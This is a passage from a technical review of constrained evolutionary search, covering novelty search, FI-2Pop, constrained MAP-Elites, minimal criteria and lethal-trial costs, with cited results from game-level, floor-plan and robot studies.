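The diversity score compares maps tile by tile, so it can be high for maps that play the same way. As Liapis and colleagues point out, a map and its mirror image play identically, but they may differ in most of their tiles. The score also covers only the final population, so a search that visited many kinds of map and then abandoned them would get no credit for them.

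Preuss, Liapis and Togelius, in *Searching for Good and Diverse Game Levels* (2014), compared novelty search with random generation on the same kinds of map. Their version ranked unplayable maps last, much as MCNS does. They ran each method 21 times, picked six representative maps from each run and measured each map's distance from its nearest neighbour. On small maps, novelty search based on tiles scored 0.563 for tile diversity, compared with 0.550 for generating 20,000 maps at random and keeping the playable ones.

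They also rated the maps on six strategic qualities, such as whether each base has resources safely nearby. Novelty search, this time based on visual features such as symmetry, scored 0.558 on average, the same as random generation. Two methods that searched for quality scored around 0.85 and were at least as diverse on most measures. A high tile diversity score on small maps therefore doesn't show that a search has found anything difficult to find. Large maps are a fairer test, since random generation did not reliably produce any playable ones, but Preuss and colleagues did not try FINS or FI2NS on them.

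Results also depend on whether a study counts infeasible designs as discoveries. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) describes a search for novel houses in a game like The Sims. Without a minimum quality standard, the search found 181 novel houses on average, compared with about 62 when houses had to score at least 0.1 or 0.2 to breed. Many of the extra houses probably fell below the standard, since the average house scored only 0.033 without it. Liapis and colleagues avoid counting infeasible designs by measuring diversity only among playable maps.

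*Sentient Sketchbook* reports a small user study that comes closest to testing whether anyone wants the results. Five people from the games industry drew maps over 24 sessions while the tool suggested alternatives evolved from their sketches. Half of the suggestions came from FINS and half from searches for particular strategic qualities. Users accepted 22 suggestions, six of them from FINS. They tended to choose the FINS suggestions early, when they were short of ideas, and preferred the others for polishing a nearly finished map. The study didn't include a version of the tool that discarded unplayable maps, so it can't show whether keeping them produced better ideas.

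In one case, an infeasible parent led to a design that somebody chose. A user had scattered a few resources on an otherwise empty map, which was unplayable because it had no bases. Liapis and colleagues report that novelty search turned this sketch into a complete, playable map, which the user adopted. But the sketch was infeasible only because it was unfinished, which makes it quite different from a design that someone had forbidden.

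### Later uses of the method

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between MCNS, FINS and FI2NS. The 2013 and 2015 papers agree closely, but they come from the same three researchers and use the same kind of map. Later work has mostly used the method without testing what the infeasible parents add.

The survey *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) reports that researchers have used constrained novelty search extensively to design the look of spaceships. In one such study, *Exploring the Visual Styles of Arcade Game Assets*, Liapis used FINS to assemble ships from ready-made parts. One constraint was that no part may sit in a weapon's line of fire, which a program can check from the picture. The search found several distinct visual styles. But it used only mutation, where FINS gained least on the maps, and the study did not compare FINS with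 MCNS.

A method called "constrained novelty search" may not keep infeasible designs. *Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2022) uses the name for a system that repairs buildings by removing floating blocks. The system then enforces its one remaining constraint with a death penalty, discarding any building with no room for an entrance. Its results are therefore not further evidence that keeping infeasible parents helps.

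A variant by Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, in *Constrained Surprise Search for Content Generation* (2016), includes an explicit safety rule. The program designs pairs of weapons for a shooting game, one for each of two computer-controlled players. Early random designs often blew up whoever fired them, so a pair counts as safe only if the players kill themselves at most once in a match. The safety score is

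$$f_s = 0.9^{\,n}$$

where $n$ is the number of such deaths, and a pair must score at least 0.9. The weapons must also be evenly matched and produce 20 kills within the time limit.

Infeasible pairs breed in their own population, which favours high total scores for safety, balance and effectiveness. Among feasible pairs, selection favours surprise, meaning that players die in places that a simple forecast from the last two generations did not predict. In 25 runs, this method ended with an average of 5.8 distinct groups of feasible weapons, compared with 3.0 when the program scored feasible pairs at random. Both versions kept infeasible parents, so the gain came from selecting for surprise.

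The larger problem is that the program tests unsafe weapons to score their safety. It has simulated players fight a match of up to 20 minutes with every pair of weapons. The infeasible population can evolve toward safety only because the program has already run its members and counted the deaths.

### From maps to robots

Liapis and colleagues suggest using their methods for walking robots. They note that in existing work on four-legged robots, a simulation stops when the robot's body drops below a certain height, and the controller gets a novelty score of zero. They propose keeping these controllers in a second population. FINS would favour those that fall later or get up again, while FI2NS would favour those that behave differently from one another.

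Both proposals involve running controllers that fall. To avoid that, FINS, like FI-2Pop, would need to predict how badly each controller will break the rule. FI2NS would need no measure of failure, but it would have to predict an unsafe controller's behaviour in enough detail to tell whether that behaviour is new. That could be harder, and FI2NS widened the search more than the other methods did when starting from a known large map with recombination.

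This difficulty does not show up in the map experiment because a map's description is also its appearance, so the program can measure the novelty of an unplayable map as easily as that of a playable one. For unsafe controllers, the program could compare descriptions instead of behaviour, which would need neither a trial nor a prediction. But very different controllers can behave in the same way, so a population with varied descriptions might still have offspring that all walk alike.

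## Does it also help when the search fills a map of diverse designs?

MAP-Elites secures variety more directly than novelty search, by reserving a place for each kind of design. Several teams have combined it with the two-population idea from FI-2Pop, so that infeasible designs also get reserved places and can breed. The combination has produced varied, playable game levels and varied floor plans. But nobody appears to have rerun one of these programs without its infeasible designs, so it is unclear how much those designs contribute.

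### Two populations in every cell

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the MAP-Elites algorithm. The user chooses a few features, such as a game level's symmetry and number of enemies, and divides each into intervals. Each combination of intervals, one per feature, is a cell.

1. Generate some random designs and put each one in the cell that matches its features.
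2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of the design in it.
3. Measure the copy's features and performance.
4. If the matching cell is empty, store the copy there. Otherwise, keep whichever of the two designs performs better.
5. Return to step 2.

A weak design stays on the map until a better one turns up in its cell, and it is as likely to become a parent as the best design on the map. The survey *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) reports that choosing parents this way works surprisingly well. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites also tends to find a better top design than other leading algorithms, because it explores more widely.

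These steps protect unpromising designs but don't address forbidden ones. *Talakat* (Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced Constrained MAP-Elites, which gives each cell a feasible and an infeasible population. Designs compete within each population by broadly the same standards as in FI-2Pop.

In constrained MAP-Elites, an infeasible design competes only with other infeasible designs in its cell, so each kind of design can approach feasibility separately. In theory, this combines the strengths of FINS, which bred unplayable strategy maps towards feasibility, and FI2NS, which favoured diversity among them. According to *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity*, most earlier work with constraints paid no attention to diversity among infeasible designs.

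### Talakat's bullet-hell levels

Talakat is a language for describing levels of bullet-hell games, in which the player has to dodge an enormous number of bullets. Each level is a script that sets up invisible "spawners", which release either bullets or more spawners. When Khalifa and colleagues tried plain MAP-Elites on these scripts, some levels created millions of spawners in a fraction of a second. This slowed the search so much that it explored very little, which is why they added the infeasible populations.

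A level is feasible if it stays under a fixed number of spawners and has at least 10 bullets on screen for more than half of its frames. A game-playing program attempts each level, and three features are measured from the attempt: how often the program had to change its movement, how many bullets came close, and how much of the screen they covered. Each feature has 11 possible values, so the map has 1,331 cells. Each cell can hold 50 levels, shared between a feasible and an infeasible population. A feasible level's score depends on how long the program survives. An infeasible level's score is survival multiplied by the share of frames that contain any bullets.

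Suppose a new level has 10 or more bullets on screen in only 40% of its frames, which makes it infeasible. The player survives to the end and sees at least one bullet in 70% of frames, so the level scores 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. Its features are 3, 1 and 2, so it joins the infeasible population of the cell with those values. Later the search picks it as a parent, and a mutation makes one spawner fire more often. The offspring has 10 or more bullets in 60% of its frames, which makes it feasible. Its busier screen changes the features to 4, 1 and 3, so it joins the feasible population of a different cell. The parent stays where it was. Papers on the method describe designs as moving between cells and populations, which in a case like this means that the offspring joins a different cell and population from its parent.

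Two details of Talakat limit what infeasible levels can contribute. The score for infeasible levels has no term for the number of spawners, so a level with far too many gets no direct credit for coming closer to the limit. When a cell overflows, the program also removes infeasible levels first, so a cell with 50 feasible levels has no infeasible ones left. Possible stepping stones therefore disappear from the parts of the map where the search has found the most playable levels.

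Khalifa and colleagues ran the search nine times for 24 hours, each time with a different combination of dexterity and planning time for the player. The number of levels the player could survive grew during the runs, and the levels found for more dexterous players demanded more movement. One run produced far fewer good levels than the others for no known reason. Khalifa and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the effect of the settings is hard to separate from luck. They report neither the share of the 1,331 cells the search filled nor any figures for plain MAP-Elites, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

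The player also had to attempt the infeasible levels, because the features, the infeasible score and the test for enough bullets all depend on what happens during play. Breeding towards feasibility may have reduced the number of very slow levels, but the program still ran every level it generated. A search for robot controllers that worked this way would run every dangerous controller it generated.

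### When a program can file a design without running it

Unlike FI-2Pop, constrained MAP-Elites needs an infeasible design's features to assign the design to a cell. Whether measuring those features requires a run depends on which ones the user picks.

The tool in *Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2019) suggests dungeon rooms while a designer edits one by hand. A room is feasible if the player can reach every open tile. The tool sorts rooms into cells by features that a program can compute from the layout, such as symmetry and similarity to the designer's own room. It can therefore check an infeasible room, place it in a cell and breed from it without anybody playing it. In one session, the number of cells without a feasible room fell from eight in generation 3,722 to one in generation 7,088. That last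 cell contained no infeasible rooms either.

A year later, *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2020) compared this method with the tool's previous algorithm, which looked only for the best room. Coverage in the table is the average share of the seven features' range that each search explored.

| Search | Average quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Map with two features at a time | 0.89 | 36% |
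| Map with all seven features | 0.78 | 52% |
| Previous search for the best room | 0.92 | 22% |

The previous algorithm ran for 5,000 generations but stopped producing new rooms after 13. It was a version of FI-2Pop, so it too bred from infeasible rooms, and the extra variety therefore came from the map.

In *A General-Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room-based Environments* (2022), Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis describe FI-MAP-Elites, which keeps one map for feasible designs and another for infeasible ones. Each cell holds a single design, and the algorithm takes parents from each map in turn. This is almost the same as constrained MAP-Elites with room for one feasible and one infeasible design in each cell, except that the two maps don't have to use the same features. For a robot, the feasible map could record how controllers behave, while the infeasible map recorded only what a program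 can work out from their descriptions. Sfikas and colleagues mention using different features but didn't test it.

Their task was to draw floor plans with given rooms, areas and connections, subject to eight constraints that a program can check from the plan. Preliminary tests led them to replace the usual count of satisfied constraints with a graded score for each constraint. Suppose a plan has five rooms and breaks only the rule that every room must be in one piece. The plan scores (7 + 0.8)/8 = 0.975 if four rooms comply and (7 + 0.4)/8 = 0.925 if two do. A simple count would give both plans 7/8, so the search would not favor the one that is closer to meeting the rule.

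Sfikas and colleagues tried 34 specifications on three kinds of grid, with 10 runs of 524,288 evaluations for each combination. With fixed square or hexagonal cells, the search needed on average no more than a few hundred evaluations to find a feasible plan, and it eventually filled 38% and 37% of the feasible map, respectively. With a grid that could itself evolve, the search took 4,370 evaluations to find one but eventually filled 53%. So feasible designs can be rare at first and still turn out to be highly varied.

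The program also repairs its offspring, so this coverage can't all be credited to infeasible parents. Each mutation damages a plan, for example by deleting a room, and then tries to repair it. A feasible parent can therefore produce a feasible offspring through a broken plan. That plan is also a forbidden intermediate, but it exists only during the mutation and is never stored in either map or selected as a parent. The results don't show how much of the coverage came from repair and how much from the infeasible map.

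*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) adapts the two maps for interactive apartment design. The program shows four feasible plans, the user picks one, and the program breeds the next 10,000 offspring only from plans with similar features, both feasible and infeasible. In tests with 12 simulated users, the guided search usually matched their tastes better on average than ordinary FI-MAP-Elites, but ordinary FI-MAP-Elites filled more of the map in all 12 cases. Both versions bred from infeasible plans, so the comparison measures only the effect of the user's guidance.

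### Constrained MAP-Elites beside FI-2Pop

In *Intentional Computational Level Design*, Khalifa, Green and colleagues (2019) used both FI-2Pop and constrained MAP-Elites to make short scenes for a version of *Super Mario Bros*. They wanted scenes built around particular moves, such as a high jump or stomping on an enemy.

They used FI-2Pop in two ways. In one, a scene was feasible if a strong game-playing program could finish it but a handicapped version, such as one unable to run, could not. In the other, the handicapped version wrongly treated a certain move as fatal. Constrained MAP-Elites had an easier test, since only the strong program had to finish the scene. Its map recorded which of eight moves or events the program used, giving 2⁸ = 256 possible cells. Each cell had room for one feasible scene and 20 infeasible ones, so most of the storage was for scenes the program couldn't finish.

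Over five runs, constrained MAP-Elites found scenes ranging from flat ground, where the player used none of the eight, to one where it used all eight. It took half as long as the other two approaches because each scene needed only one player. The scenes also met a weaker standard. A player could cross the scene with all eight by walking over some blocks and avoiding the enemies. We therefore can't tell from the study which algorithm is better at the same task. In all three approaches, players tried every scene, including infeasible ones.

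It does illustrate a problem with unreliable feasibility checks. The strong player sometimes made mistakes, so a scene could pass the test in one generation and fail it in the next. One scene that was supposed to require running passed because the handicapped player walked straight under a falling enemy, when it could have finished the scene by waiting. In a safety setting, a search could similarly favour designs that pass only because the check is flawed.

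Gallotta and colleagues provide a closer comparison, since they used both algorithms to design the same spaceships with the same quality score. After 50 generations, the best ship scored 2.89 with FI-2Pop and 2.58 with constrained MAP-Elites. At least for short runs, this goes against Mouret and Clune's finding that a map tends to produce a better top design as well as more variety. When constrained MAP-Elites concentrated on the cells with the best ships, its top score rose to as much as 2.80, but it filled fewer cells.

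### Making the violations themselves the map

Constrained MAP-Elites usually sorts designs by features unrelated to the constraints. In *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019) instead gave each constraint its own axis, divided into five bands from no violation to a violation greater than 1. Each cell keeps the best-performing design for its combination of violation levels. Feasible designs occupy one corner of the map, and the remaining cells are for infeasible designs.

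This can preserve stepping stones that are far from feasible. In the knapsack trap described earlier, a search stuck with 25 medium items had to swap them all for one large item in a single mutation, because it discarded the packings in between. A map with narrow bands of excess weight would keep those packings. Adding the large item first makes the packing 100 units overweight, but no other packing that heavy is worth nearly as much, so the map keeps it. Removing the medium items one at a time then produces the best packing in one lighter band after another, until only the large item is left. The search escapes in 26 small steps. However, it has to evaluate badly overweight packings, and for unsafe designs that would normally mean running them.

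The method did poorly on standard test problems. Fioravanzo and Iacca tried it on the 18 problems of a 2010 competition, in versions with 10 and 30 variables, and ran each version 25 times. Every run found a feasible design on five problems, all with constraints that only set limits, but no run found one on seven others. Most of the difficulty came from constraints that require an exact value, which random mutation rarely hits. εDEag, a leading algorithm for these problems, found feasible designs in every run on all 18 problems with 10 variables and on 17 with 30. Where the method reliably found feasible designs, they usually performed worse than εDEag's by several orders of magnitude.

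Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest that the map may spend too much time on infeasible designs, and the proportion of infeasible cells supports this. A problem with two limits has 25 cells, only one of which is feasible, and the algorithm chooses parents evenly from the occupied cells. Once the map is full, 24 out of 25 parents are infeasible. This doesn't support the death penalty, though, because εDEag also tolerates infeasible designs. It starts with loose constraints and gradually tightens them, and it uses information about which direction leads towards feasibility. The map does neither, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having so many infeasible parents.

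The infeasible cells were more useful as information, since they show how much relaxing each constraint could improve performance. Fioravanzo and Iacca don't report how often infeasible parents led to the best feasible designs.

### Do the infeasible parents make the difference?

No published study appears to have removed the infeasible designs from constrained MAP-Elites and changed nothing else. Most of the evidence therefore shows that programs that use infeasible designs as parents work, but not that those parents are the reason.

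The result of such a test isn't obvious, because breeding from infeasible designs uses up offspring. FI-MAP-Elites takes half of its parents from the infeasible map. Suppose feasible parents have feasible offspring 40% of the time and infeasible parents 10% of the time. Out of 100 offspring, 20 + 5 = 25 are then feasible, compared with 40 if all parents had been feasible. The five feasible designs from infeasible parents replace 20 that feasible parents would have produced, so they increase coverage only if they fill more new cells than those 20 would have. Using infeasible parents looks better if checking a design takes much less effort than running it, since the search has then used 25 trials instead of 40.

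Gallotta and colleagues come closest to the missing test, because they also tried their method for choosing infeasible parents inside constrained MAP-Elites. The version that had done best in FI-2Pop raised the top score there only from 2.584 to 2.585, while the share of cells filled fell from 6.2% to 5.8%. Perhaps it matters little which infeasible designs breed once a map preserves variety, or perhaps the neural network had too few examples to learn from. Either way, infeasible designs continued to breed, so the experiment can't show what would happen without them.

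No one appears to have traced the designs on a finished map back to infeasible ancestors. Gallotta and colleagues argue that, depending on the shape of the feasible region, some designs can be reached only through infeasible ones. But they don't report how many of the final ships had infeasible parents, although their program kept records of such offspring. Counting infeasible ancestors would be a start, but it wouldn't show whether the search needed them. Covert's replays in Avida showed that an ancestor can be on the route to a discovery without being necessary for it.

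Recent papers differ in how they treat designs that break the constraints. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) uses a variant of MAP-Elites to arrange objects in a robot's workspace. It lowers the scores of layouts that break the constraints so that they are less likely to enter the map. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), from the neighbouring field of multi-objective optimisation, keeps a separate archive that favours infeasible designs. It selects candidates that compare well with the main population on the goals themselves, and if there are too many, it prefers those closest to the feasible boundary. This may be a good way to find promising stepping stones, but it requires knowing how well a forbidden design performs.

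## Why can search keep discovering when every failure is discarded?

Some searches never use a design that fails a pass-or-fail test as a parent, yet they keep producing new designs. This suggests that search doesn't need forbidden designs as parents, but the result may not extend to fixed safety rules. The tests in these searches are mostly easy to pass, and what passes them often changes as the search goes on. A fixed safety rule may be hard to pass and may allow the same designs throughout.

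### Keeping robots inside the maze

*Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) introduced MCNS, the version of novelty search with a pass-or-fail test, because plain novelty search works poorly when robots can leave the maze. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) gives staying inside the maze as an example of a suitable criterion. Among the robots that pass, MCNS chooses parents by novelty alone. In two maze experiments, it found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or search guided by the goal.

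The search discarded many robots here, but they probably led nowhere. Requiring robots to stay inside the maze still lets them crash into walls, and those early crashes were the stepping stones in Lehman and Stanley's original example. Requiring robots never to touch a wall would have discarded those stepping stones. The same algorithm could therefore do better under one rule and much worse under another, even though both rules sound reasonable.

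MCNS searches at random when it has no design that passes, as happened on the large game maps, so Lehman and Stanley suggested starting from a passing design. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, make this a requirement, because if only passing designs may breed, a search without one ends at once. They add that finding the first one can be a hard problem in itself.

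### Mazes and solvers that test each other

In MCNS the experimenter writes the criterion. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, instead let two populations supply each other's criterion. One consists of mazes and the other of neural networks that steer a robot through them. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) sums up the rule: a solver may reproduce if it solves a maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one solver solves it. The search works like this:

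1. Start with mazes and solvers that already pass, so that each starting solver can solve one of the mazes and each maze has a solver.
2. Make an altered copy of a solver and let it try the mazes. Keep it as a possible parent if it solves at least one, and discard it otherwise.
3. Make an altered copy of a maze and let the solvers try it. Keep it if at least one succeeds, and discard it otherwise.
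4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The algorithm doesn't score quality, measure novelty or keep an archive of past behaviours. A solver that barely gets through one easy maze is as eligible to reproduce as one that solves every maze.

Suppose the search adds a wall to a maze and discards the new maze because no solver can get through it. Later, an altered solver appears that turns corners more tightly. The search keeps this solver because it solves some other maze, but it happens to be able to handle the extra wall too. If the search now adds the same wall to the same maze again, the new maze passes. The earlier rejection only delayed that maze, because the test depends on what the solvers can do at the time.

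The rule doesn't reward harder mazes, but Brant and Stanley report that the mazes grew more complex as the solvers evolved, and that a single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them. The solvers' ability to keep up is more informative than the growth in complexity, since mazes can become more complex just because changes add walls.

The rule has a loophole because one easy maze can qualify any number of solvers, so a whole population could keep qualifying on it without learning anything new. Later work on the method caps the number of solvers each maze can qualify. Once a maze reaches its cap, further solvers have to solve a different one. This kept the population varied without comparing the solvers' genes. Another extension lets mazes expand without a fixed limit, and a third evolves robot bodies together with their controllers.

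These results show that a search can discard every failure and keep going for a long time. To find out whether it loses anything by doing so, someone would have to run the same search but keep the unsolved mazes in a separate population and use them as parents, as FI-2Pop does with infeasible designs.

### Chromaria: tightening and removing the test

Soros and Stanley built an artificial world called Chromaria in which the pass-or-fail test is the only selection. Its creatures are small coloured images, each with a neural network that senses the colours below and ahead of it. A newborn creature moves around and may try once to "plant" itself. It succeeds if its colours are similar enough to those on the ground, and its body then stays there as part of the landscape. Every creature that plants joins a queue of up to 100 parents, which take turns reproducing. Creatures that fail to plant disappear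 without offspring.

The program sorts the pixels into eight colours and compares the creature with the ground:

$$m = \sum_{c=1}^{8} |p_c - q_c|$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the creature that has colour $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of the ground it senses that has that colour. In the original version, planting succeeds if $m$ is less than 1. For example, if a creature is half magenta and half blue, and the ground is 60% magenta, 10% blue and 30% white, the differences are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. They add up to $m = 0.8$, so planting succeeds.

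#### When newcomers cannot open new places to plant

Each planted body changes what later creatures can match. A creature with some black in it may find nowhere to plant at first, but once a few partly black creatures have planted, their descendants can be blacker still. Soros and Stanley hypothesise that evolution can be open-ended only if new designs create new ways of passing the test.

They checked by making creatures unable to sense one another, so the creatures could match only the original coloured border and white background. They ran each version five times from each of two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions. The population spread into new places and colours in every normal run and in none of the restricted ones. The variance in creatures' positions, a measure of how varied their paths were, was about 3.4 times as high in the normal runs from one starting creature and 2.5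 times as high from the other.

Both versions used the same written rule, but in the normal runs, what satisfied it kept changing. Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to a fixed safety rule, and the result is discouraging for a search that relies on the rule alone. But Chromaria has no other pressure towards variety, whereas MCNS, which also works with an unchanging criterion, rewards novelty among the designs that pass.

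#### How strict the test is

Soros and colleagues then varied the test. They ran 20 worlds with the original threshold, which they express as an 87.5% match, and ten each with a stricter threshold, a looser threshold and no test. Every run started from the same creature and lasted 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days.

The percentages make the tests sound harder than they were. They are calculated as if $m$ could reach 8, but both sets of shares add up to 1, so $m$ can't exceed 2. An 87.5% match therefore requires the creature and the ground to have just over half of their colour in common. The table's second column converts each threshold in this way. The third gives the average number of colour types, out of 216, that appeared among the parents at some point in a run. The last gives the average number of separate clusters of colour types among the parents at any one time.

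| Test | Colour in common | Colour types found | Separate clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (95%) | More than 80% | 51 | 1.3 |
| Moderate (87.5%) | More than 50% | 178.5 | 2.2 |
| Forgiving (75%) | Any at all | 216 | 8.6 |
| None | None needed | 216 | 12.2 |

Tightening the test from moderate to strict cut the number of colour types by more than two thirds. In the strict worlds, the population hardly moved beyond the magenta and blue of the first creature. This is direct evidence that restricting which creatures can be parents can prevent most of a search's discoveries. The strict rule didn't have to be hard to pass to have this effect. With any test, including the strict one, the share of creatures that planted successfully rose steadily and roughly doubled over the run. Soros and colleagues point out that strictness therefore differs from the proportion of designs that fail.

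A safety rule's rejection rate can be a misleading measure of how much the rule hinders search. A low rate may mean that the rule is loose, or that the search has settled into a small region where designs rarely break it.

The worlds with no test were chaotic at first and then stopped changing. Many creatures crashed into walls, and creatures lost the ability even to try to plant, although the program would have allowed any attempt. Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion, which goes somewhat further than their result supports. Without the test, nothing favoured creatures that could plant, so the loss isn't surprising. The landscape stopped changing because only creatures that try to plant leave a body behind, but the creatures themselves still came in every colour type. The experiment does show that a search without any selection can lose a useful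 ability.

The Chromaria experiment doesn't settle whether failures are useless as parents. In its worlds with no test, failures bred on equal terms with successes and soon overwhelmed them. FI-2Pop and constrained MAP-Elites keep the two apart, so successes never compete with failures. Nobody seems to have tried this separation in Chromaria. It would be most interesting in the strict worlds, where the failed creatures presumably included most of the new colours.

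### Predators that have to catch something

Kachler and Miras (2023), in *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots*, tried to find out whether the criterion has to be explicit. They put 30 simulated spider-shaped robots in a walled arena, starting with 16 prey and 14 predators. All of them could already walk, and a small evolving network decided which way to turn. The network also set a "tag" of 1 or −1, and robots could see only opponents with the same tag as their own.

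A predator reproduced by catching a prey robot, and its offspring then took over the prey's body. The test for prey was vaguer, since the nearest prey robot reproduced whenever a predator died of hunger, if it was close enough to the predator. A third of all new controllers were random, so if inheritance made no difference, robots with inherited controllers should account for about 66% of successes.

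Over ten runs, 72.5% of the predators that caught something had inherited their controllers, so evolution had helped them a little. Of the prey that were caught, 65% had inherited theirs, which is no better than chance. Predators closed in on their targets at an average of 1.95 centimetres per second, while prey moved away at 0.67.

Kachler and Miras take this as evidence that reproduction has to depend on an explicit behaviour. It may instead show that a criterion works when passing it depends on a skill. Catching prey takes skill, but a prey robot could be near a dying predator because it was good at dodging or because it was about to be caught. The two species being compared also had different roles. Prey didn't age, which Kachler and Miras acknowledge may have reduced the pressure on them, and prey spent 60% of their time against the walls, which no robot could sense. A cleaner test would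 have run the same species under both kinds of criterion.

So the study is weak evidence, but it fits with Chromaria on one point. A pass-or-fail test removes designs, but if passing requires some ability, the test also preserves that ability.

### When throwing failures away costs little

Safety rules often fail to do this second job, because a rule that only forbids harm is easiest to satisfy by doing nothing. A robot that stands still, for example, never hits a wall. Soros and Stanley say that a minimal criterion should require some interaction with the world, and they disqualified creatures that tried to plant where they were born. A search that used only a rule against harm would probably fill up with inert designs. It would also need something such as a reward for novelty or a second criterion that requires some useful action.

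How much a rule hinders search depends on whether the designs it removes were dead ends or the only way through. If nine offspring in ten fail but the tenth can carry on in any direction, the search needs about ten times as many offspring for each step. This slows the search but doesn't stop it, and it takes far fewer offspring than jumping over several forbidden designs in a row, as in the earlier bit-string example. Searches like MCC appear to face mostly this milder slowdown, because a small change to a passing design often gives another design that passes.

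Covert's ban in Avida was harsher because it rejected programs less fit than their parents. A minimal criterion doesn't compare designs with one another, so a lineage can get worse in every other respect and still continue as long as it passes. Soros and colleagues argue that this lets through innovations with no immediate benefit, which a search for the best design would discard. A fixed safety rule also lets these innovations through if they are safe.

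Whether safe designs lie close together depends on the problem. For a slow robot with a wide stance, most small changes to a safe gait probably give another safe gait. For a running robot, safe gaits may be separated by many gaits that make it fall.

The main difference between a fixed safety rule and these searches is that the rule's rejections are final. In MCC, a maze that is too hard at first may be acceptable later. POET also limits how hard a new course may be, but the same course can go from too hard to acceptable to too easy as the walker's score on it rises with training. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, removing tasks that no model in the current population can solve.

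A search with a moving test can still get stuck. In *Watts*, Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022) describe this happening when they rebuilt POET. One type of walker quickly learned to cross flat ground so well that its score exceeded the upper limit, but it struggled to reach the lower limit on harder courses. Few courses fell between the two limits, so the search stopped adding the difficult ones it normally would. Dharna and colleagues fixed this without changing the test, by adding some randomness to how the walkers chose their actions. They also note that a pass-or-fail test gives a search very little information about which way to move. A search that has lost its passing neighbours therefore can't use the test to work out where to find others.

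A rule against falling over stays fixed as the robots improve, but the set of designs that satisfy it can grow, as happened with the fixed rule in Chromaria. A leg swing that topples one robot may be safe on a later one that has evolved better balance. Rules about outcomes therefore leave some room for rejected features to return in a safer form. But a rule that forbids a feature outright, such as any gait in which all four feet leave the ground, blocks every discovery that needs that feature, however much the robots improve in other ways.

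### Discarding a failure after it has happened

All of these searches test a design by running it. A solver has to attempt a maze before the program can reject the maze, and a creature in Chromaria wanders through the world before it plants or fails. The tests therefore limit which designs become parents, but not which ones run. By contrast, when a program can check feasibility in advance, FI-2Pop can breed from infeasible designs without having to run them.

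The evidence from minimal criteria therefore concerns how much a search loses by refusing to breed from failures. It suggests that the loss can be small, which is useful for a search that neither runs nor breeds from designs that a checker rejects. But it doesn't address the harm done while finding out which designs fail. Each of the longer Chromaria runs produced 350,000 offspring. If those had been real robots and only one in a hundred had failed destructively, the search would have wrecked 3,500 of them, even though none of the 3,500 had offspring.

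## What happens when only running a design shows that it is unsafe?

For many rules about physical harm, such as a rule against falling over, only running a design can reveal a violation. The search then can't determine in advance which offspring are safe to run. This alone can prevent a discovery, however freely the search selects parents.

### What a program can learn without a trial

*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) classifies constraints by four properties. The two that matter most here are whether a program can confirm that a design is feasible without running it, and whether the check gives a degree or only a yes or no. The table uses the paper's examples.

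| | The check gives a degree | The check gives only yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| The description is enough | The amounts in a budget must add up to at most 100 | A software setting must be one of two named options |
| Only a run can tell | A cost that the simulator calculates must stay under a limit | A simulator flags toxicity, but not when it occurred or how bad it was |

FI-2Pop works fully only for constraints like the budget. With the software setting, a program can store infeasible designs and breed from them without running them, but it can't steer them towards feasibility. It could instead select them for being different from one another, as FI2NS did with unplayable maps. For the constraints in the bottom row, the program has to run each infeasible design before it can assign it to the right population, and by then the run may already have done harm.

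The third property is whether a run still gives meaningful results when a design breaks the rule. FI-2Pop can work even when the results aren't meaningful, because it never uses an infeasible design's performance. The last property is whether the constraint has been specified in the program. Hidden constraints typically show up as unexplained crashes, which give a search no indication of how to reach a feasible design.

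Another kind of check measures how far a design is from the limit only when the design passes. Le Digabel and Wild describe a program that is cut off if it doesn't finish within 10 seconds. We can learn how much time a finished run had to spare, but not how far over the limit a stopped run would have gone. The walking robot's safety margin has the same gap. FI-2Pop can't use such a measure to guide its search, but most of the safe search methods below can, because they need only the margin by which safe designs pass.

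Whether a constraint can be checked without running the design depends partly on how someone writes the problem. If a programmer puts a simple limit inside a simulator, only a run can reveal a violation. It is more useful to rewrite a constraint so that no run is needed. On the walking robot described earlier, joint limits let a program enforce, without a trial, the rule that the legs must not strike the body.

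### What a lethal trial costs

In *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments*, Allmendinger and Knowles (2011) measured what a search loses when it discovers unsafe designs by running them. They imagined a set of swallowable robot capsules that receive new control software by radio. Bad software can wreck a capsule, and nobody can replace a wrecked one. In their simulation, 30 such units each test one design per generation for up to 200 generations. A lethal design destroys the unit that tests it, so every later generation has one fewer test.

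Each design is a string of 50 bits, scored on an artificial landscape with adjustable ruggedness and structure. Ruggedness increases with the number of other bits that affect each bit's contribution, while structure gives a few bits much more influence than the rest. The program draws 1,000 random designs, starts with the best 30 and treats anything that scores below the 250th as lethal. Allmendinger and Knowles ran each method 100 times, using a new landscape each time. These are the average best scores on a rugged, structured landscape, where the first three methods change one bit per offspring.

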